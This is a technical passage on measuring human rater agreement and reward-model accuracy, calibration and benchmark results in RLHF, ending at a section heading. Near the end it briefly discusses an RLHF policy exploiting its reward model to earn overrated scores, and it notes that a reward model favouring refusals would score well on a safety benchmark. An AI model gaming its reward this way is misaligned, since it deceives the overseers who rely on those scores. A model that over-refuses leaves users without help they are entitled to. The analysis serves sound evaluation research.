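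Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of items that raters give one of the labels. In the harmfulness example, $p_e$ falls to 9.5% and AC1 is 0.91. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) prefers Gwet's measures because unbalanced labels don't lower them. That makes them more stable, but an AC1 of 0.91 would also hide the raters' failure to agree on what was harmful, so it is best to publish the table of counts as well.

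AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by counting near misses as partial agreement. Meta used it for *Llama 2* (2023), where three annotators judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. It was lower for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model was clearly better. A developer can therefore raise agreement just by comparing less evenly matched models.

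### The 63% figure

In a comparison of Anthropic's researchers, crowdworkers and a reward model on about 320 test examples, the researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. The 95% margin of error for a sample of this size is about 5 percentage points either way.

The reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned to predict. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging can explain this, because a model trained on many crowdworkers' choices can learn the typical choice without repeating individual raters' lapses. Suppose each pair has a typical choice, and researchers and crowdworkers each make it 75% of the time, independently. They would agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs, while a model that always made the typical choice would agree with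 each group on 75%.

So the result doesn't show that the reward model had better judgement than the people who trained it. The difference was also small. The reward model was several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, so Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unusually hard.

They called 63% agreement poor compared with two OpenAI projects, InstructGPT and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the latter of which had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. The last column below converts each rate to kappa, assuming balanced labels.

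| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers and labelers | 77% | 0.54 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |

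The 63% and 77% figures are the most directly comparable, since both measure agreement between researchers and hired raters. The summarisation team trained its labelers to agree with its researchers. New labelers practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Anthropic chose its workers for their writing and let them decide what "helpful" meant.

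The tasks also differed, because labelers could check a summary against its source text, while Anthropic's workers could discuss anything. The summarisation team also left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Even so, its agreement rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest ones.

Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed written instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They selected the contractors who produced the training data using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' rankings. But contractors who didn't go through this screening agreed with each other more often than those who passed it, though the unscreened group may have judged easier comparisons. Either way, the result is evidence against screening as the main reason for OpenAI's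 higher figures.

### Agreement in newer datasets

More recent figures cover a similar range. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples and describes 60–75% as common in earlier work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 overall and ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

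Agreement can be lower on emotional subjects. Three annotators for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, agreed on only 57.6% of comparisons on average, and one pair agreed no more often than expected by chance. But raters comparing responses about dementia care in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 that Watts and colleagues found for Indian languages.

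How ties are counted can change agreement rates a great deal. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which human judges agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option and 81% when ties were excluded. A paper that reports only one of these rates should state whether it includes ties.

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets because their creators removed the disagreement first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw labels.

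The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. For example, if four annotators had chosen −3, 1, 2 and 2, the team would drop the −3. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Removing outliers may produce cleaner training data, but only the kappa from before any filtering measures how well the annotators agreed.

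Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons after similar filtering. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. Because filtering had raised kappa so much in the earlier dataset, it is hard to tell from the new figure how much the recruitment helped. The team also dropped pairs with large disagreements because they might be "overly subjective". If some of those disagreements came from differing values, the dataset overstates how much people agree.

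### What disagreement can mean

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, they understood the question differently, they have different values, or they have no settled preference. The agreement rate doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement. Each of the simplified cases below would produce an agreement rate of about 63%.

| Cause | What happens | Same rater's agreement when asked twice |
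|---|---|---|
| Error | One response is better, and each rater finds it 75% of the time | 63% |
| Ambiguous question | 75% of raters read "helpful" as informative and 25% as supportive, which decides every choice | 100% |
| Differing values | 75% of raters hold one view and 25% the opposite view | 100% |
| No settled preference | 26% of pairs have an obvious winner, and raters pick at random on the rest | 63% |

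Asking the same rater the same question again is a good way to tell a firm preference from a guess. A rater with firm values should make the same choice, while one who was guessing often won't. But some repeated choices are errors rather than firm preferences, because a rater who doesn't know a fact will probably make the same mistake twice.

Discussion can reveal errors and misunderstandings. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons, and 65–80% of the time when they didn't. Much of their disagreement apparently came from details that one person had missed or weighed differently. Some people may also have given in to a confident colleague, so it would help to have everyone choose again privately afterwards.

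Raters may disagree because a question is ambiguous or because their values differ. A developer can separate the two by defining the question more precisely and checking whether the disagreement shrinks. For example, two raters may disagree about the year Malaysia became independent because one is thinking of 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and the other of 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If they still disagree after the developer names the event, ambiguity does not fully explain the disagreement.

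### Do raters have a preference at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should establish whether raters' choices reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the responses and that the task captures them. Survey research gives reason to doubt both assumptions. A 1964 study by Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were barely related. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

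The paper sorts ratings into four kinds and recommends treating each differently. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference, which the rater forms while answering, contains some information but changes with the context. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a rater misunderstanding it, and the developer should fix the task or screen raters. Only a genuine preference, which stays fairly stable, should serve as an ordinary training signal.

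The proposed tests check whether a rater gives consistent answers:

- to the same item on different occasions
- to the same question in different words
- when the responses appear in a different order
- to different items that involve the same value.

None of these would reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

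The researchers tried the first two tests on existing datasets in which people score responses or prompts out of 100. PRISM contained 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by one person, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistencies involving exactly identical items and judged 57% to be non-attitudes. That percentage applies only to the inconsistent cases, not to PRISM ratings as a whole.

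In PluriHarms, people score how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. For similar prompts, scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but this figure is less useful because more than half of the cases came from pairs where one prompt really was more harmful.

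This is good evidence that scores out of 100 are unstable, but weaker evidence that pairwise comparisons are, and developers adopted those partly because people struggle to score consistently. Someone could give a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, yet always prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

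Removing the least consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The choice of annotators therefore affects the results, but the consistent ones were not necessarily right. Consistency and high scores may be linked partly because someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

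As the paper says, it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models. When the summarisation team tried a related approach, leaving out labelers with low agreement did not help its reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. I would therefore use consistency tests first to find bad questions, and be more cautious about using them to remove people.

The tests need not require much extra labeling. The summarisation team already drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. A developer could show a few of these questions to the same labeler again some weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order.

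### Whose judgement the labels represent

Even if every rater has a firm preference, a developer has to decide whether to average away their differences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice depends on the rater's role. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with the authority to make decisions that the developer should respect even if it disagrees.

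| Role | Who should judge | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the developer would | As noise, which the developer can average away or overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, so a majority label can work |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the result, so record the split |
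| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

Agreement rates are a sensible quality check for the first two roles. For the others, low agreement may mean that the public is divided, and removing dissenters would defeat the purpose.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence, because Bai and colleagues relied on the "wisdom of the crowd". If the crowd's judgement was worth collecting because it was independent, 63% agreement with researchers is not necessarily a failure, since the researchers' choices can't be the only standard.

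Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. The developer could decide the assistant's tone, knowledgeable raters could check medication doses, and a representative group could decide whether the assistant should take a side on a political controversy. This seems right, although someone still has to decide how to weigh the judgements when they conflict.

### The case for majority labels

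Majority labels are well justified when one response really is better. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. The same reasoning implies that a majority is less accurate than a single rater when raters are usually wrong, as they might be about a persuasive false claim. If each of the three raters is right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 43% of the time.

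In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and the labelers' mistakes were independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%, so probably some mistakes were shared or some pairs of summaries were almost equally good. The team still usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. That is reasonable for training, since a reward model averages over many raters.

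Majority rule can also be fair when there is no correct answer. An assistant often has to give one default reply, and choosing the one that most people prefer is easy to explain. Coyne notes that people who lose one vote may accept the result more readily if they might win others. That argument is much weaker for a minority that loses every time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

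Picking the majority winner can also hide other acceptable answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of the raters accepted.

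The 79% figure alone doesn't support Chua and colleagues' interpretation that there are several valid cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real differences in perspective. The study does show that a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable.

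Developers who collect several labels for the same comparison can train the reward model on the proportion of raters who prefer each response. If two of three raters prefer A, the training target is 67% for A, much as *Constitutional AI* used an AI judge's probabilities as labels. This distinguishes a close call from a unanimous one, but the developer must also record each rater's choice to find out whether the same people are always in the minority.

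## Measuring how well a reward model agrees with people

A reward model learns from raters who often disagree, so it can't match every choice. An accuracy of 70% may be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the labels are. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, not just how they rank the responses.

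### Accuracy and the training loss

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy over $N$ held-out comparisons as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i^+ > r_i^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r_i^+ = r_i^-]\right)$$

Here $r_i^+$ is the score of the response the rater chose and $r_i^-$ is the score of the one the rater rejected. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A tie counts as half a point, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. Ties are rare when a reward model outputs a long decimal, but common when an AI judge marks responses out of 10.

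This rule covers only ties in the model's scores, not pairs the rater finds equally good. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference, so their accuracy figures leave out many of the closest comparisons. Suppose raters can't decide on 20% of pairs and a reward model gets 74% of the rest right. Counting each undecided pair as half correct would lower the model's accuracy to 69%.

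Training doesn't maximise accuracy directly. It minimises a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the raters' choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i^+ - r_i^-)}}$$

The comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A confident error therefore adds much more than a narrow one, although both lower accuracy by the same amount.

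### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Suppose every comparison has a majority choice, the response that most people would prefer. Two judges each pick it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both pick it or both miss it, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. Setting $a$ to 0.63 gives $q \approx 0.755$. A perfect reward model, one that always gives the majority choice the higher score, would therefore match a single judge's label only about 75% of the time. All of its apparent errors would be cases where the judge disagreed with the majority.

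| Two judges agree | Highest accuracy against single labels | Highest accuracy against the majority of three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |

The first three rows also show the effect of sampling error. The 63% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

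The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If some are easier than others, the ceiling is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case from the previous section, where 26% of pairs have an obvious winner and judges guess on the rest, a perfect model can match only 63% of single labels. For two judges drawn from the same group, the true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula.

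It also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally reliable judges, which is doubtful. If the researchers picked the majority choice 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that crowdworkers picked it only 66% of the time. If the researchers picked it 65% of the time, crowdworkers would have to pick it 93% of the time. The two groups may also have had different ideas of what "helpful" meant, and a reward model could learn the crowdworkers' idea without agreeing much with the researchers. The ceiling should be based on the agreement between two crowdworkers.

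Finally, the calculation assumes that the model can't tell who the rater was. Anthropic's workers wrote the messages as well as choosing the responses, and about 20 people produced most of the early data. A model could learn to recognise a worker's writing and predict that person's preferences, which would let it exceed the ceiling, but only on test data from the same people.

If the assumptions hold, a developer can estimate the share of pairs on which the model picks the majority choice as $(s - (1-q))/(2q-1)$, where $s$ is the observed accuracy against single labels. With $q$ at 0.755, an accuracy of 70% means the model picks the majority choice on 89% of pairs.

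### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two responses' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. When the gap is $d$, people should prefer that response with the Bradley–Terry probability, $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

To check this, the developer groups held-out pairs by score gap and counts how often people preferred the higher-scoring response in each group. Of 200 pairs with a gap close to 1, a calibrated model should get about 146 right, or 73%. If the model gets 160 right, or 80%, it is under-confident. Multiplying every score by 1.39 would fix that group without changing accuracy, because the same response in each pair would still score higher.

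Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their data for this test instead of the usual 5%, because each group needs enough pairs for a reliable count. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident, meaning crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted.

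A reward model can be well calibrated without being accurate. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If the order of the responses is random, that prediction is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help choose between them. A model can also rank every pair correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If 75.5% of people prefer the majority choice on every pair, the correct gap between the two scores is 1.13, so a model with gaps of 3 is badly over-confident. The best possible loss in this case is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

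Calibration is only known for the kinds of responses tested. Bai and colleagues limit their claim about calibration to responses like those in the training data and to score gaps within the range they checked. They found calibration got worse at higher scores, where they had few comparisons.

### Better responses and polished falsehoods

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of comparisons and found that its accuracy fell as the responses got better. It agreed with people 74% of the time on responses from the initial model, 70% on responses chosen by rejection sampling, and 67% on responses from the RLHF policies. A calibrated model is typically 74% accurate on pairs whose scores differ by about 1.05, and 67% accurate on pairs whose scores differ by about 0.71.

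The same model took all three tests, so the fall doesn't mean that the reward model had become worse. The paper suggests that good responses are harder to rank because the differences between them are subtler, the training data contains fewer of them, and their scores are closer together. Raters probably also agree less about them, which would lower the ceiling on accuracy. If two crowdworkers agreed on only 57% of the comparisons between RLHF responses, the ceiling would be about 69%, and an accuracy of 67% would be excellent. The paper reports only one agreement figure, and it doesn't cover those comparisons, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the labels.

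The team also checked independently whether its crowdworkers' choices had trained the reward model to prefer the right responses. It used a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had published in 2021, for which the company's own researchers had chosen the better responses. The reward model scored 86%, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by Google researchers.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the mean human score includes each person's lapses, which largely average out in a reward model trained on many people's choices.

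The reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The worse one describes the Electoral College fluently, but says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 votes, when there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270 votes.

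Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote this false answer, while the reward model was trained only on text from language models, so the example may have been too unlike its training data. The labels could also be responsible, because crowdworkers did little fact-checking and would probably have preferred a confident explanation of the Electoral College in many comparisons. A better test would use false answers written by language models, so that unfamiliar text could not explain the result.

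### Benchmarks with a built-in right answer

*RewardBench 2*, a newer benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), contains 1,865 questions, each with several responses for the reward model to score. Some of the false answers to the factuality questions come from language models that the team told to make subtle errors.

About 70% of the prompts are messages that people had sent to chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. Most questions have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct response highest. The team used a different method in each of the six domains to decide which responses were correct. The last column shows the scores of the top-ranked reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork AI.

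| Domain | Questions | How the team decided what was correct | Top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged accuracy separately and had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Code checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics for when a model should refuse, then a manual check | 96.7% |
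| Focus | 495 | The correct response answers the real prompt; the others answer a slightly altered one | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check of all the valid answers | 81.2% |

Almost none of this measures agreement with ordinary users. Malik and colleagues chose verifiable answers because they consider human preferences too subjective a target. This removes most rater noise, so the ceiling should be close to 100%. However, a high score shows only that the reward model agrees with the team's definition of correct. In the safety domain, each question has one response that declines the request and three that comply. A reward model that always favoured refusals would score very well there, but many users would hate the results.

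The questions about ties in RewardBench 2 have several correct answers, which a single human label can't capture. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a rater who has to choose between "red" and "green" will pick more or less at random. RewardBench 2 instead checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9. The order is right, but the model fails the second check because the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.3) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.8).

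Scores on four-way questions look lower than pairwise accuracy because guessing earns 25% rather than 50%. If guessing is rescaled to 0 and a perfect score to 100, 66% on four-way questions becomes 55, while 67% on a pairwise test becomes 34. The overall score weights all six domains equally, so each question in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as one in the focus domain.

That average doesn't show how much models differ in individual categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5% overall, compared with 84.1% for the Skywork model, but it was 12 points better at math and 18 points worse at focus. A developer training a math assistant would want to see the math scores as well as the average.

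### Agreement with people on newer data

A reward model can score very well on one set of labels and poorly on another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench, a pairwise test of chat, safety and reasoning, but only 64.2% on a benchmark of real human preferences. When models improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, their scores on other tests variously rose, fell or stayed the same.

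The Skywork team also trained a separate reward model on each of dozens of public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena predicted human preferences most accurately, at 69.4%, but scored only 52.2% on RewardBench 2, where the best of these models scored 66.7%. The votes apparently taught the model what voters like but little about which answers are correct. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons predicted general human preferences only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

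For their own reward models, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with people on an internal set of held-out comparisons:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 75.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 81.2% |

The meaning of these figures depends on how people labeled the data. For the data that guided training, Skywork's annotators had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI models, but they made the final decisions themselves. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. "Human agreement" here is therefore closer to agreement with a careful fact-checker than with a typical user.

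The team also tested how well other methods reproduced these careful labels:

| Method of relabelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

About three quarters of the pairs in the wider dataset are objective. With that mix, people without AI tools would match the careful labels about 80% of the time. If the internal benchmark has a similar mix, the 8-billion-parameter reward model agrees with the labels about as often as a person without AI tools does. The 93% in the last row is harder to interpret, because the language models saw examples labelled by the same annotators and could copy their habits as well as their standards.

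Agreement with ordinary users is lower, at least for public reward models. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on Arena votes with a clear winner. One was a private model that Arena had trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other was a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on a different base model from the one that scored 81.2%. The margins below are 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

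| Domain | Votes | Arena's private model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6 | 57.3% ± 7 |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% ± 6 | 70.8% ± 8 |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% ± 6 | 65.5% ± 7 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% ± 4 | 59.6% ± 5 |

Across all 891 votes, the private model is right 75% of the time and the public one 62%, but accuracy varies by subject. The private model does much better than its average on math, where voters probably agree more because answers are right or wrong. On coding, the public model is barely distinguishable from guessing.

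The public model scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2, so its poor results here don't show that it is a bad judge of correctness. Arena trained its model on votes from the same site, which reflect any preferences those voters have about length and formatting. This makes Arena's model the better choice for predicting Arena votes, but not necessarily for judging code.

The two reward models also disagreed systematically. Li and colleagues used each one to rank the same 18 language models on 500 everyday prompts, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. Random errors would largely average out over that many prompts, so the reward models must have favoured different kinds of response. Accuracy alone can't reveal this, because it counts errors without showing whether they consistently favour one kind of response.

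*DualEval* divides each score by the standard deviation of all the scores, then converts the gaps between scores into preference probabilities. If the standard deviation is 3, a gap of 3 becomes 1, and a predicted preference of 95% becomes 73%. The paper calls the resulting probabilities calibrated, but the scaling uses no human choices. The low calibration errors it reports on Arena prompts measure how well its ranking method reproduces these probabilities, not how well the probabilities match people's votes.

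### General-purpose models as judges

Developers can also ask an ordinary language model which response is better. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with existing human labels on 1,000 test examples from each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each judge either scored the two responses separately from 1 to 10 or compared them directly. The researchers averaged the direct comparisons over both orders of the responses.

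| Judge | Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Separate marks | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | Direct comparison | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Separate marks | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Direct comparison | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | Separate marks | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | Direct comparison | 71.4% | 71.2% | 67.2% |

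Marking each response separately did better than comparing the two directly in almost every case, which is surprising because people find comparison easier. The size of the advantage depends on how the researchers counted ties. Suppose a judge marks the preferred response higher on 60 pairs, lower on 20, and the same on another 20. Its agreement is 75% if ties are left out, but 70% if each tie earns half a point.

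The harmlessness results are too far apart for position bias to be the whole explanation. A judge that always chose by position would score 50% after averaging over both orders, so GPT-4 would have had to do this on about four fifths of pairs to fall from 79% to 56%. The wording of the comparison question is a more likely cause. A developer who had tried only the wording that produced 56% would have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't recognise harmful responses.

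On helpfulness, the best judges are close to the 75% ceiling implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement figure, so they may have little room to improve on these labels. Llama-3.1-405B exceeded that ceiling by 6 points on harmlessness. This is possible because the 63% came from a mixed sample that the researchers suspected was unusually hard, so each kind of comparison needs its own ceiling.

Tests against expert judgement are harder to interpret because expert labels are expensive, so samples are often small. Suppose experts pick the more promising proposal in each of 100 pairs of research proposals, and an AI judge matches 60 of their choices. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the judge's score is only just distinguishable from guessing.

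The experts' labels are predictions about which research is worth doing, and they may be wrong. A score near 50% is no evidence that the model has better judgement than the experts, although that is possible. If two equally reliable experts agreed on 75% of the pairs, a perfect model could reach about 85%, so this model would have plenty of room to improve.

### How to report agreement

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a reader needs. A developer can fill the gaps in five steps:

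1. **Use fresh data.** Collect new comparisons after training, preferably from raters and prompts that played no part in it. If the test data has to come from the same collection, put whole conversations on one side of the split, because turns from the same conversation share most of their text. For public benchmarks, search the training data for copied prompts. Skywork's team removed any training example that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt.
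2. **Report each domain separately.** State what counts as correct in each one, how many pairs it contains and what happened to ties. About 400 pairs give a margin of 4 to 5 points when accuracy is near 70%.
3. **Measure the human ceiling.** Ask a second rater from the same group to judge a random sample of the pairs in each domain. The ceiling lies between their agreement rate and the value from the formula above. Don't estimate it from the average size of the majority among a few raters. Three people flipping coins produce an average majority of 75%.
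4. **Check calibration.** For each range of score gaps, give the predicted win rate, the observed win rate and the number of pairs. Do this by domain as well, since over-confidence in one can cancel under-confidence in another.
5. **Test pairs of close quality.** Compare responses from neighbouring snapshots, or from models with similar Elo scores. Don't select pairs by the reward model's own score gap, because a calibrated model will always be close to 50% on pairs that it scores almost equally.

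A reward model for a coding assistant might match raters' choices 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, on 400 fresh comparisons without ties. Two raters agree on 68% of a sample, so the highest achievable accuracy is between 68% and 80%. Where the scores predict a 73% win rate, people prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. Accuracy is only 58% on responses from neighbouring snapshots. Overall, this reward model predicts raters' choices about as well as could be expected, but the developer should still ask people before choosing between two late snapshots.

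## Using the scores to guide training

A developer who trains a policy with RLHF has to choose a reward model, when to stop the run, which snapshot to keep, and when to collect new comparisons. Reward-model scores cost almost nothing to collect, but the policy is trained to raise them, so they are a biased measure of its progress. Human comparisons are better evidence but expensive, and detecting a 20-point Elo gap between two snapshots takes about 2,400 of them.

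### Why Anthropic's predicted gains were too high

Bai and colleagues measured this bias in their 2022 assistant. They fitted Elo scores to crowdworkers' comparisons of snapshots from the final training runs. They also predicted each snapshot's Elo score from its average reward-model score, at 174 points per unit. The crowdworkers' choices showed that the assistant had improved significantly, but the predictions overstated the gain.

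To find out why, the team calculated the scores in two more ways, using the conversations from the crowdworkers' test. Each row below differs from the row above in one way.

| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | Source of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction during training | Held-out prompts | Reward model | Average score |
| Average score on live conversations | Crowdworkers' test | Reward model | Average score |
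| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' test | Reward model | Wins and losses |
| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' test | Crowdworkers | Wins and losses |

Switching from held-out prompts to live conversations removed a significant part of the gap. On the held-out prompts, the policy adds one response to a conversation that other models produced. In the live test, the two snapshots together write all of the assistant's turns. The paper doesn't explain why this shrinks the predicted gain. It may be because each conversation continues from the preferred response, so the weaker snapshot often builds on a good answer from the stronger one.

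Switching from average scores to wins and losses made little difference, even though a few very large score gaps can inflate an average. Bai and colleagues also suspected that score gaps might not add up across snapshots. If snapshot C scores 2 units above B, and B scores 2 above A, the formula predicts that C beats A 98% of the time. That may be too high even if the 88% predicted for each neighbouring pair is right.

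The last step compared the reward model with the crowdworkers on the same responses, and some of the gap remained. The team attributes this to the policy, which they think had learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. That is plausible, but ordinary disagreement between raters would also produce a gap here. Suppose most people would prefer the later snapshot's response in 70% of pairs. A reward model that always matched the majority would give that snapshot a lead of 147 points. If each worker makes the majority choice only 75% of the time, the later snapshot wins 60% of the workers' comparisons, and its lead is 70 points.

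A developer who repeats this test can correct for rater noise by counting the reward model's predicted probabilities instead of whole wins. If a calibrated reward model gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, the snapshot gets 0.73 of a win. If the gap still widens from one snapshot to the next, that is much better evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

### A test that needs no new comparisons

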